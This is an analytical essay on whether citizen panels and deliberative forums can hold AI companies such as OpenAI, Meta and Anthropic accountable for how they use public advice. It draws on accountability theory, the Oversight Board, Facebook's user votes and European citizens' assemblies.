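The table applies Bovens's elements to three kinds of participant. The first answers an online survey anonymously for a fee, the second attends a weekend deliberative poll, and the third sits for three years on a standing assembly chosen by lot. None of the company processes described so far included the third kind, so that column shows what suitable rules could achieve.

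| | Survey respondent | Weekend participant | Standing member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must she give reasons to? | Nobody, unless the survey asks for them | Her small group, informally | The other members and the public |
| Who can question her? | Nobody | Her small group, until the event ends | Members, reporters and petitioners at hearings |
| Who can judge her conduct? | The survey firm, for careless answers | The organizer, for misbehavior | An independent official, for misconduct |
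| What can happen? | She loses the fee or later invitations | She has to leave the event | She loses her seat, or a new panel reviews the decision |
| Is she accountable to the public? | No | No | Partly |

The anonymous survey respondent is the least accountable participant, but it is hard to see why anyone should want her to be more accountable. Much like a voter with a secret ballot, she owes nobody an explanation. Anonymity protects her from angry strangers and from the company, and she claims to speak only for herself. Some surveys ask for reasons, as OpenAI's exercise did. Readers can judge those reasons, but they cannot ask follow-up questions of someone they cannot identify.

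Participants in a weekend forum have to listen to objections, which is an advantage, but the forum dissolves on Sunday evening. An organizer could ask for volunteers to meet the public a month later and answer questions. They could describe the discussion and defend their own votes, but not explain why several hundred other people voted as they did.

Members of a standing panel can be made to face people who remember what they did last year. Under Guerrero's plan, a third of each legislature would leave every year, so 300 of the 450 members would remain to answer for the previous year's decisions. Members may also have time to develop professional norms. Mansbridge describes networks of officials who monitor one another to protect their shared reputation. Such monitoring seems plausible among colleagues who work together for three years, but very unlikely among strangers who have met once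 on a video call.

Longer service also makes money more important. Bovens cites research that traces the idea of accountability to 1085, when William I of England made property holders render a count of what they owned. Subjects answered to the king, and people came to expect rulers to answer to them only much later. A panel member who depends on the company's money may end up answering to the company, as those subjects did to the king.

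Paying a participant does not by itself make her answerable to the company. Without payment, people who cannot afford to lose a weekend's wages would stay away, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects paying representatives with the old democratic ideal that ordinary citizens should be able to serve. A flat fee gives the company no influence over a participant's answers, because everyone receives it whatever they say. A fee for finishing a survey gives the company influence over whether she finishes. Payment becomes a danger when the company can reduce or withhold it for contributions it judges to be poor, since participants may then try to guess what the company would consider good.

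Guerrero would pay members at least $100,000 a year, or slightly more than their normal income if that is already higher. A member who used to earn $30,000 would have a strong reason to avoid losing such a salary. If a company paid the members of a standing assembly similar sums and could dismiss them, they would have to satisfy the company before anyone else. The company could reduce this pressure by giving the whole budget in advance to an independent body that had no power to vary anyone's pay.

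Payment may also change why people take part. Mansbridge cites a 1971 experiment in which people solved puzzles in three sessions. Some were paid for each puzzle in the second session, and when the experimenter left the room in the third, they solved fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid. She says researchers have replicated such experiments many times. A fee for each completed questionnaire is more like that payment than a salary is, so the effect may be a greater risk for surveys than for assemblies.

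Reselection threatens independence more than a flat fee does. A participant who hopes for another term has an incentive to please whoever decides on reappointment, as an elected official does with voters before an election. If the company decides, it is the only one she needs to please. It need not threaten anybody, because members would soon notice which colleagues it invited back.

Survey respondents face a weaker version of this pressure. A polling firm may drop people who answer carelessly, but respondents often do not know which answers the firm's client would prefer. The simplest protection for a standing assembly is a single fixed term, with the next members chosen by a lottery that the company does not run. Members could then disagree with the company without risking their seats, but they could also ignore the public, so the assembly would still need hearings and a way to reopen its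 decisions.

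## To whom does the company answer for what it does with the advice?

The commissioning company has the final say, so it could ignore the participants' report even if they explained their recommendation at a public hearing and persuaded everyone there. It therefore matters whether anyone can make the company explain what it did with the advice.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two views of who may demand an account from the powerful: the people who entrusted them with power (delegation) or the people affected by what they do (participation). In a democracy these are mostly the same people, since voters both choose the government and live under it. An AI developer, however, gets its money and directors mainly from investors, while its models affect users and bystanders. If a company ignored a panel because the advice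 would have been expensive to follow, that explanation might satisfy its shareholders but not its users.

### Who could penalize an AI developer?

Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability. They were writing about states and international organizations, but the mechanisms can also apply to AI developers.

| Mechanism | Who could use it on a developer | Would they react to ignored public advice? |
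|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Executives, over their own staff | Only if they had told staff to follow the advice |
| Supervisory | The board, or a foundation or trust that appoints directors | Possibly, if the company has a public purpose |
| Fiscal | Investors and lenders deciding on new funding | Probably not, unless it threatened their returns |
| Legal | Courts and regulators | Only if the company broke a law or a contract |
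| Market | Customers and shareholders, by leaving | Rarely, since few of them know about the advice |
| Peer | Other developers, universities and non-profits | An organizer could refuse to run another process |
| Public reputational | Journalists, campaigners and the public | Yes, if they could compare the advice with the decision |

Owners have the most direct control, but they are unlikely to use it on behalf of a panel. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders could not outvote him. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders with at least 2 percent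 of the shares can sue over the balance, although in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. A participant who thought OpenAI had disregarded her answers could not bring such a case. Ovadya and colleagues describe shareholder pressure as slow and blunt, which seems right for a dispute over one rule in a chatbot's instructions.

Customers can leave, but Ovadya and colleagues point out that switching AI systems is troublesome when companies have built them into devices and services. When a customer does leave, the company may not be able to tell whether she left because it had ignored a panel or because a competitor was cheaper.

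A very large customer can send a clearer signal. Abiri recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the US Department of Defense demanded in February 2026 to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given to an American company, and Anthropic sued. Yet according to press accounts that Abiri cites, US forces still relied on Claude during strikes on Iran in March because it was too deeply integrated into their classified systems to remove. The department severely penalized Anthropic for keeping a limit on its products, and the public's wishes had no formal part in the dispute.

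Federal contracts would depend on which constitutions Frazier's council of randomly selected citizens chose, so the council would use the government's purchasing power on the public's behalf. He expects large customers outside government to prefer models that meet the same standard. Customers would then have a reason to react when a company ignores public advice, which they mostly lack now. But the quarrel over Claude suggests that a government department might press for an exemption if the council chose a constitution that conflicted with what the department wanted as a buyer.

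Organizers have some power because companies benefit from a university's or non-profit's good name. Stanford, for example, could refuse to run another forum for Meta until Meta explains what it did with the results of the last one. No organizer seems to have publicly set such a condition, and those that hope for more commissions have a reason not to.

Journalists and campaigners can criticize a company without having a contract with it or owning its shares. But they need to know what the participants recommended, what the company decided and why, and they depend on the company for most of that information.

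### What OpenAI and Meta reported back

OpenAI gave the fullest reply after its collective alignment exercise, publishing examples of changes it had adopted and of changes it had not, with reasons. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, quotes an adopted change to the rule on political persuasion. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording specifies that the content must be for a broad or unspecified audience, and that the same rule applies to all politicians, parties and campaigns.

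According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the models to write more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. This matched what OpenAI already intended, but the company postponed it until it had done more research and product work on safeguards.

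These reasons are specific enough to argue with. A critic could ask whether a leaflet written for dairy farmers is really as dangerous as a message written for one undecided voter, and whether OpenAI could allow the leaflet and forbid the message. The change OpenAI adopted mainly made an existing rule clearer, while the two proposals it turned down or put off would have changed what its models do. OpenAI may have been right each time, but a reader who learns only that it "adopted changes from the disagreements" would probably overestimate what the participants achieved.

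What happened after the announcement is harder to follow. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credited public input from collective alignment with several improvements to two sections of the Model Spec, on safety limits and truthfulness, but did not specify which improvements. The notes describe three later updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, on subjects such as mental health, teenagers and false premises in users' questions. OpenAI credits none of them to the exercise.

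On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the whole document. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values the document is now based on: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI invited the public to comment on the values and the tradeoffs between them, but people who comment have no right to a reply. OpenAI also does not seem to have told the 2025 participants when it will decide on the proposals it postponed, so nobody can say that the decision is late.

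OpenAI publishes a change log, which lets outsiders compare one version of the Spec with the next. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that many changes since the first release had come from public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". That may well be true, but a reader checking this would have to guess whether a given change came from a panel, a complaint or a lawyer. OpenAI could fix this fairly easily by noting the source of each change in the log.

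Meta has made a clearer promise but reported less. It promises to "periodically update the impact that each of our Forums is having" on its decisions, and to post its progress on its Transparency Center website. Its overview of the forums, updated in March 2026, gives only one concrete example of this impact, the "mute assist" tool that followed the 2022 forum on harassment in the metaverse. That forum was not about chatbots or agents. The overview doesn't link any product decision to the AI forums of 2023 and 2024.

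Meta's separate page on the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 summarizes participants' views but reports no decision that followed. According to Meta, participants in India and the United States preferred AI agents adapted to their culture, but wanted to tell the agent their preferences themselves instead of having it infer them from their location or language. Meta could easily respond to at least this finding by stating whether its agents make such inferences and whether it plans to stop them. Meta last updated the page only four months after the forum, and it cautions there that forums often concern long-term questions. These are fair reasons for not yet reporting a decision from the 2025 forum, but they are much weaker for the 2023 forum.

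A company that is late with its updates will probably be challenged only if someone is keeping track. Ovadya and colleagues' checklist for judging a democratic process includes whether influential outside organizations focus on holding the company to the role it promised the public. An organization could do this for Meta with little more than a calendar and a list of the findings, though it would need Meta's cooperation to learn why a finding had led to no change.

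### Did Anthropic disregard its own experiment?

Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for Claude in January 2026. Abiri complains in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the document never mentions the company's 2023 experiment with public input and incorporates none of its lessons. He writes that Anthropic's research arm showed that democratic input works, and its "product arm ignored the evidence".

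The known facts about the drafting mostly support him. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Anthropic had help from "various external experts" in fields including law, psychology and philosophy. A philosopher may spot a contradiction that a thousand survey respondents would miss, but these experts are not a sample of the public. Anthropic does not appear to have given ordinary people a comparable part in writing the constitution.

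Abiri's remark about the product arm is too sweeping, however. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle from the public exercise that encouraged respect for disability rights. This seems to be the clause that Ovadya and colleagues say was used to train a deployed model. One principle is very little to show for the work of a thousand people, but it did reach a product. Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why, and it does not seem to have said what became of the disability principle.

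It is also hard to show that the new constitution contains none of the experiment's lessons. The public's principles emphasized objectivity and impartiality more than Anthropic's own did, and the 2026 constitution asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political subjects. Anthropic may have learned this from the public or thought of it independently, as most writers of such a document would. About half of the public's principles already resembled Anthropic's in 2023, so a resemblance in 2026 is weak evidence of influence. Only Anthropic can supply better evidence. It could publish the public's principles and note whether the new constitution includes each one, and why.

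Abiri thinks the experiment gave Anthropic good reason to use the results. He notes that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the model trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Anthropic compared two small models, each the size of Claude Instant, so that it could work quickly and within its computing budget. The result is encouraging, but the principles might have different effects in a much larger model, or in a constitution that relies more on explanations than on rules. Anthropic could reasonably have wanted another test before relying on the principles, but it had more than two years to run one.

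No company could have adopted everything the participants suggested, because some of their suggestions conflicted. One principle in Anthropic's account says the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, while another says it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. An obligation to explain decisions is easier to defend than an obligation to adopt suggestions, because a company can tell participants why it rejected their principle even when members of the public disagree with each other.

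Even a constitution written entirely by the public would not have covered every model. Anthropic states that its constitution covers its mainline, general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. According to Abiri, Anthropic also told *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. Participants who think they are deciding how Claude behaves should know which models that includes, because otherwise they cannot tell afterwards whether the company kept its word.

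### Does the law require an answer?

Neither EU nor US law in force in October 2026 appears to oblige an AI developer to respond to a panel's advice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, and companies may involve interested groups in drawing them up. The EU's Digital Services Act comes a little closer, because its preamble advises very large platforms to involve users and affected groups, where appropriate, when they assess the risks of their services. But a preamble doesn't create legal duties, and a platform can involve people without telling them what it decided.

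Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and has forbidden them to make materially false statements about whether they follow it. If a developer's plan promised to consult the public, the developer might have to be truthful about whether it had. The law does not cover a panel on how a chatbot discusses politics.

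US government agencies, by contrast, have long had a duty to respond. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal and invite comments. The courts require the agency to consider and answer significant comments, though it does not have to agree with them, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency does not answer a serious objection. OpenAI's revisions of its Model Spec resemble this procedure in some ways, with public comments and published explanations, but no court can send a revision back because OpenAI left an objection unanswered.

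A company that voluntarily promises to respond to a panel's advice and then doesn't might have deceived its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably on a material point, meaning one likely to affect their choices. The FTC has used this standard against companies that broke published promises about privacy. Facebook (now Meta) settled one such case in 2011 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement.

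Meta's promise of periodic updates would make a weaker case. It contains no deadline, and probably few people joined Instagram because of it. A company whose staff wrote its chatbot's rules would take a greater risk by advertising that "the public wrote our chatbot's rules," because the claim is definite and could attract customers who distrust AI companies. The FTC also presumes that explicit advertising claims are material.

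OpenAI has made some promises that would be easier to test than anything it has said about public input. For example, it promises never to use system messages, the instructions it gives a model behind the scenes, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. OpenAI also warns that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. It could cite that warning to defend a biased answer that nobody intended, but the warning would be a much weaker defense if OpenAI had written a biased instruction itself.

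European consumer law makes a similar distinction. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company misleads consumers if it says it is bound by a code of conduct and breaks a commitment in it, provided the breach is likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy or use. The commitment must be firm and verifiable. This requirement is sensible, since courts can hardly enforce an aspiration, but it gives companies a reason to word their promises vaguely.

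Consumer law also offers participants little protection if a company is open about rejecting their advice. A developer that announced it had asked 1,000 people and decided to do the opposite would have deceived no one. Participants could complain to reporters, but they would have no claim unless the company had promised otherwise when they joined.

### What happened when governments promised to respond

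Some governments have bound themselves to answer citizens' recommendations. In 2019, the parliament of the German-speaking Community of Belgium, which has a population of about 80,000, created a permanent system of citizens' assemblies. Members of each assembly present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. Politicians keep the final say, but the committee and the responsible minister must state whether and how they will carry out each recommendation, and give reasons for any they reject. Within a year, they meet the citizens again to discuss progress. A standing Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former assembly members, monitors progress between those meetings.

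President Emmanuel Macron of France promised more to the Citizens' Convention on Climate, which his government convened. He pledged that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The convention's 150 members, chosen by lot, considered how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They worked from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals.

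Macron accepted all but three of the proposals, rejecting a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministries and parliament weakened others as they turned them into law. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in less than four hours, but the law parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half. A plan for a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution's first article collapsed when the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

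"Without filter" could be taken in two ways. Macron could say that he had promised to send the proposals on, and that a president cannot promise how parliament will vote. Many members had understood him to mean that the proposals would arrive intact. At their last session, in February 2021, they gave the government's handling of their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Macron won re-election the following year, but voters were also judging him on the pandemic, pensions and the war in Ukraine, so the result tells us very little about what they thought of this promise. A company that promises to "take findings into account" invites the same dispute over what it promised, but with far less publicity.

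Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities to look for patterns in what governments do with such advice. They used a statistical model to separate the effects of the proposal from those of the process it came from. Municipalities were more likely to carry out proposals that cost less, challenged existing policy less and had more support inside the local administration. Proposals were also particularly likely to be carried out if they came from participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, or from higher-quality processes.

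The officials may have acted in good faith, since cheap proposals are often sensible and a town that cannot afford a new tram line has good reason not to build one. But municipalities answer to voters and still seem to have preferred the advice that required the least change from them. There is no obvious reason to expect a company to be more willing to accept unwelcome advice. OpenAI's treatment of political content fits the pattern, although two or three proposals are far too few to establish one. The success of participatory budgets suggests that it helps to decide what will happen to the advice before anyone gives it, when the organization does not yet know which advice it will dislike.

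### Could the panel question the company?

The French members had no formal power over the president when they gave him their marks, but they had reconvened to judge a government's conduct. None of the company panels described so far has reconvened to judge its company's conduct. In Bovens's terms, a panel that did so would be the forum, and the company would be the actor that has to explain itself.

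Most participants in Meta's forum on AI glasses wanted the wearer to control when the glasses record. Suppose Stanford invited thirty of them back a year later, chosen by lot, to find out whether Meta had followed that advice. They would need to know how the glasses on sale work, including any settings that start a recording automatically, and how often people who had been filmed complained. They would also need Meta's written reasons for any departure from the advice, early enough to read them before the meeting. Without this information, they could ask Meta whether it had followed the advice but could not check the answer.

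A right to ask questions would be of little use if Meta could send a spokesperson who had taken no part in the decision. The participants would need to question the manager who chose the settings and follow up if an answer was evasive. They would probably also want an independent engineer with them, since few could tell on their own whether "we only process the video temporarily" was reassuring.

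Some of the company's reasons might be confidential. If OpenAI explained in detail how looser rules could allow mass manipulation, for example, it might help the manipulators. In that case, an auditor bound to secrecy could examine the evidence and tell the participants whether it supported the company's explanation. The participants would have to trust the auditor, so the company should not choose her.

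If the explanation is poor, the mildest useful consequence would be a published finding on whether the company followed the advice, followed it in part or disregarded it without good reason. The company could agree in advance to print this finding wherever it claims to have consulted the public. It could also agree to reopen the decision within a fixed time, or to let the organizer withdraw its name. All of these measures leave the final say with the company. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that democratic processes can create accountability by revealing the difference between what the public wants and what a company does alone. Journalists, regulators and customers could all use the published finding to hold the company to account.

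The people who gave the advice may not be the fairest judges of how it is used. Members of the French convention had spent nine months on their proposals, and any amendment, even a sensible one, would have disappointed some of them. A follow-up panel could mix former participants, who know what they meant, with newcomers who have no attachment to the result. The members of Belgium's Citizens' Council have all served on an assembly, which gives them experience but may also make them partial.

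Such a panel would need less authority than one that writes rules, because the thirty people asking Meta why the glasses record as they do would not be deciding anything for other users, including those who disagreed with them. They would need a right to an answer, which Meta could grant by contract before the first forum met. But if Meta could cancel the contract as soon as the questions became awkward, the participants would again depend on its goodwill.

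## Could a company give a panel binding power, and would that help?

A company that promised to carry out a panel's decisions would have more reason to back out than one that promised only to answer questions, because obeying is usually more burdensome than explaining. Ovadya and colleagues say that to hand over a decision, a company must integrate the process into its operations, commit itself to the outcome, and be able to bind itself technically and legally.

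Integration is mostly a matter of organization. Staff have to give participants the context they need, put their decisions into effect and start a new process when one is due. Suppose a panel decides that a chatbot may not use information about people's worries to sell them things. Staff must have already told the panel what the chatbot can infer about those worries, and they must then change the model's training or instructions. If the panel decides a week after the company has finished training its next model, the decision may have no effect for months, even if the company sincerely promised to follow it.

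A company can commit itself internally, privately or publicly, even if it has no way to enforce the commitment against itself. Critics can at least quote a public promise. But Abiri warns in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. He cites Sam Altman, who in 2024 described advertising as "a last resort" for OpenAI, which announced personalized ads in January 2026. Altman had never ruled advertising out. A company that wanted people to rely on its promise to a panel would have to word it more strictly.

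Binding itself to a panel's decisions is the hardest condition for an AI developer to meet. It could set up its software to require a digital key, held only by the organizer, before any new version of its rules on persuasion takes effect, but it would still own the servers and could rewrite the software. It also cannot guarantee that a model will always follow a rule, since training only makes a behavior more likely. In practice, a panel's decisions could bind the company in what it trains and instructs its models to do, and an auditor could test how often the models comply.

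Ovadya and colleagues also warn against giving panels binding power too quickly. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a company that binds itself to their decision may have to carry out a poor one.

### Charter, contract, trust and directors' duties

Four legal instruments could help a company keep its word, though each leaves it a way out.

| Instrument | Integration | Commitment | Ability to bind |
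|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate charter | Could require a panel before certain decisions | Public and formal | Strong until directors and shareholders amend it |
| Contract with the organizer | Could fix deadlines, staff and access to information | Public only if the parties publish it | The organizer can sue, or agree to weaker terms |
| Trust | Pays for the panel but gives it no place in the company's decisions | Shown by money already handed over | Protects the budget, not the decisions |
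| Directors' duties | Directors may prefer to keep decisions themselves | A public purpose can support a promise | Could become a reason to break it |

Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, directors manage a company unless its charter gives a power to someone else. A charter could therefore let a panel decide certain rules. Directors and shareholders could repeal the clause later, but they would have to vote on it and file the change, whereas a company can let an ordinary promise lapse without telling anyone. Panel members who exercise a board's powers may also take on a board's duties, which few people paid for a single weekend would want.

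A contract is easier to arrange, but somebody has to be willing to enforce it. If the organizer is the only other party, the company and the organizer can agree to change the terms. A company could also give users the right to sue, but a court might award a user a few dollars for a bad chatbot answer without ordering the company to follow the panel's rule.

Directors who must balance profit against a public purpose can cite that purpose when they keep a promise that costs the company money. But if a panel's rule turned out to help swindlers, they could also argue that their duties required them to drop it. A sensible commitment would include a narrowly defined exception for emergencies, because otherwise the directors will decide for themselves what counts as an emergency when one arises.

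### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has bound itself to outsiders more firmly than any other AI developer seems to have done, but for posts on its social networks, not for AI. When it announced the Oversight Board's charter, Facebook (2019) publicly committed to implementing the Board's decisions on content. Under the current charter (Oversight Board, 2023), members can instruct Meta to allow or remove a post, or decide whether it should carry a warning screen. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) give Meta seven days to carry out an order about a post, unless doing so could break the law. Meta must apply the decision to identical posts in a similar context only if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity to do so.

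The Board only advises on policy. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse. The Board has made more than 300 recommendations in five years, and Meta has implemented 75 percent of them, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. That is a high rate for advice, but the figure counts a clearer notice to users the same as a major change in what they may post.

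In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg began to dismantle Meta's fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports that the Oversight Board sharply criticized Meta in April for acting "hastily". The Board could not reverse these changes. It could still overrule Meta on a particular post, but it judges posts against Meta's own policies and values, and Meta had just rewritten the policies.

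Meta also had a large part in choosing the people who hold this power. It picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other original members jointly with them. A committee of the Board now proposes new members, the whole Board votes on them, and the trustees of a separate trust appoint or reject them. Meta appoints the trustees. Users may suggest candidates but have no vote at any stage. Members can serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content, which is good protection against pressure from Meta.

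The trust exists to protect the Board's money. According to Lawfare, Facebook first put in $130 million, meant to last six years. Meta cannot take back what it has paid, but the bylaws let it decide on future funding after reading the trust's annual reports. In 2024, Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the funding and told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. The sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board.

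A month later, Meta added $13 million to keep the Board going through 2028. Carozza, writing as co-chair in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, said Meta had also renewed its promises to refer difficult cases and respond publicly to recommendations. The arrangement has survived, but an irrevocable trust secures only the money already in it. As that money runs down, the Board's members know that Meta will decide whether to add more. The criticism of April 2025 suggests that this has not silenced them, since Meta's money was already paying them then.

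Meta also kept the power to withhold information from the Board if Meta judges that it is not "reasonably required" for a decision. The Board cannot review messages on WhatsApp or Messenger. Amending the charter takes a majority of the trustees, a majority of the Board and Meta's agreement, so neither Meta nor the Board can change the Board's charter powers alone.

Meta did well on integration by the standards of Ovadya and colleagues. It assigned staff to prepare cases, built the software for appeals and set deadlines for its own replies. An AI developer could copy most of this, but that would not give it a public mandate. Abiri makes this argument about court-like boards in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*.

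### Facebook's user votes

Starting in 2009, years before it created the Board, Facebook let users vote on certain changes to the site's terms and its policy on personal data. The result bound the company only if more than 30 percent of users voted.

| Vote | Ballots | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 0.32 percent | About 75 percent for the new documents | Adopted them |
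| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04 percent | A majority against the changes | Made the changes |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07 percent | 88 percent for keeping the old documents | Made the changes and ended the votes |

The first vote fell far short of the threshold, but Facebook decided to ignore it that time, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). The company also said it would consider lowering the threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. The threshold was still 30 percent three years later. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) concluded that Facebook had not listened to its users in June 2012.

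In November 2012, Facebook proposed another set of changes, one of which would abolish the votes. The Daily Dot reported that more than 20,000 user comments triggered a vote on the proposal. Facebook vice president Elliot Schrage announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that 589,141 people wanted to keep the existing documents. DW reported in *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) that 79,731 supported the changes. About 300 million people would have had to vote for the result to bind Facebook.

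Facebook had a reasonable case for not obeying the vote. The voters were self-selected and made up less than 0.1% of its users. A random sample of 1,000 people would have been a better guide to what the other billion users wanted. Schrage pointed out that Facebook had advertised the vote by email and in people's news feeds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, thought the threshold and the one-week voting period made it hard for the vote to succeed, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*.

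Facebook received about as many ballots in December 2012 as in April 2009. It waived its threshold in 2009, when the voters agreed with it, but applied the threshold in 2012, when they did not. Facebook had published the rule in advance, so following it broke no promise. But a company that can choose when to waive its own threshold is bound only by results it likes. And because nothing outside Facebook protected users' right to vote, they could lose it through the same procedure that was supposed to give them power.

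### Deferring to people one cannot control

Drawing on both cases, a company could write a panel's power over general rules into its charter, fund the panel for decades and require no minimum turnout. The panel would then be much more powerful, so it would matter much more that nobody outside the company had authorized its members or could hold them to account.

Cristina Lafont, a political theorist who defends elections against lottocracy, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if a small group chosen by lot makes binding decisions, everyone else must show "blind deference". Patients often have good reason to defer to doctors, but they can choose a doctor, ask for her reasons and switch if they stop trusting her. People outside a panel have no comparable control over its members.

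Supporters of such panels can appeal to Fishkin's idea that a panel models what an informed public would think. Lafont thinks this fails because, by the end of deliberation, the members no longer think like the population they came from, and people outside the panel have not heard the arguments that changed the members' minds. Most panels are also divided. If 300 members vote to let a chatbot argue users out of conspiracy theories and 200 vote against, an outsider can't tell which side she would have taken.

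Lafont's objection is weaker against a company's panel than against a legislature chosen by lot, because chatbot users are already subject to rules set by employees they did not choose and cannot dismiss. Users might even find a panel easier to trust than those employees, since its members have no sales targets.

However, binding power could also make it harder for users to get a bad rule changed. When a company's staff write the rules, journalists and customers know whom to blame for a bad one, and the staff can change it the same day. A company that has bound itself to obey a panel can say it has no choice. It should still have to answer for what its product does, but it could no longer change the rule itself, which is the remedy people usually want.

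A company can easily ignore a weak panel, but a strong one imposes rules on people who have no say over it. Lafont prefers that citizens use panels to challenge officials and start public debates, not to settle those debates.

### Ratification, second panels, time limits and appeals

Designers could make a strong panel more acceptable by letting the public approve its work, as voters nearly did with the electoral system that British Columbia's assembly proposed. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri proposes returning a draft constitution for AI to the public for debate, changes and then ratification. This is the best answer to the lack of authorization, because people would consent to a text they could read.

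Facebook's experience shows how hard this would be. With a turnout threshold of 30 percent, probably no rule would pass. Without a threshold, an organized group or a network of fake accounts could decide for everyone. Voters would also have to accept or reject a long document whole, and people affected by a chatbot they don't use would have no vote. Ratification therefore suits a few important principles better than a rulebook that changes every few months.

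A cheaper option would be for the company to put the same question to a second panel, with a new sample of people and a briefing by different writers. The Oversight Board has a similar procedure. All members see a panel's draft decision before it becomes final, and a majority of them can have a new panel review the case. If a company's two panels reached the same answer, that answer would be less likely to result from a biased briefing or an unrepresentative sample. Their agreement would still not amount to the public's permission. But if outsiders could demand a second panel by petition, they would gain a little of the control that Lafont finds missing.

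A panel's binding power can also be temporary. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind a company for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. Expiry limits the damage from a mistake and prevents one panel from setting the rules indefinitely. But if the company's own rules return when the decision expires, the company can simply wait. Keeping the panel's rules in force until another panel has met would give the company a reason to convene one on time.

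Appeals do the most for someone harmed by a rule, because she can start one without waiting for a new panel. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes short, published deadlines, an impartial reviewer and remedies that can correct both the rule and the outcome. A company should not be able to choose which cases the reviewer hears or withhold the records. Meta's arrangement with the Oversight Board falls short of this standard because Meta can refuse to give the board information. Appeals also depend on people noticing that something went wrong. Someone skillfully persuaded by a chatbot may never find out how it was done, so rules on persuasion would also need regular testing.

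### What public law could add

All of these safeguards need the company's consent unless a legislature imposes them. A legislature could also authorize a panel on behalf of its own citizens.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri also considers courts that would interpret an AI constitution. Ordinary constitutional courts apply general principles to one dispute after another, which gives people a place to contest what the principles mean. But an AI constitution works mainly as a set of abstract principles for training, and Abiri accepts that developers cannot constantly retrain models after releasing them. If a court ruled that a model had misapplied a principle, a full remedy might have to wait until the next model. As a partial solution, his later paper suggests that developers could also translate the public's rules into the instructions and filters around a model, which they can change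 without retraining it. Auditors could compare those instructions with the public text.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* would leave the rules for government's own AI to statutes and agencies. For private developers, Abiri suggests industry codes under a regulator's supervision, city authorities, or professional bodies with public duties. Panels could propose rules, and the institution responsible for adopting them would have to accept the proposals or justify departing from them. The public could also petition for changes, and the institution would have to respond. Only systems that significantly affect matters such as speech or access to opportunities would need this process.

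These proposals would add a legal duty to answer and an author that the public already recognizes, but people could still dispute their authority. Abiri addresses the problem of borders by letting different places add local rules to a common base, which leaves open who writes the base. An agency's authority comes from an elected government that many citizens may distrust, and industry codes can give the industry a large role in writing its own rules.

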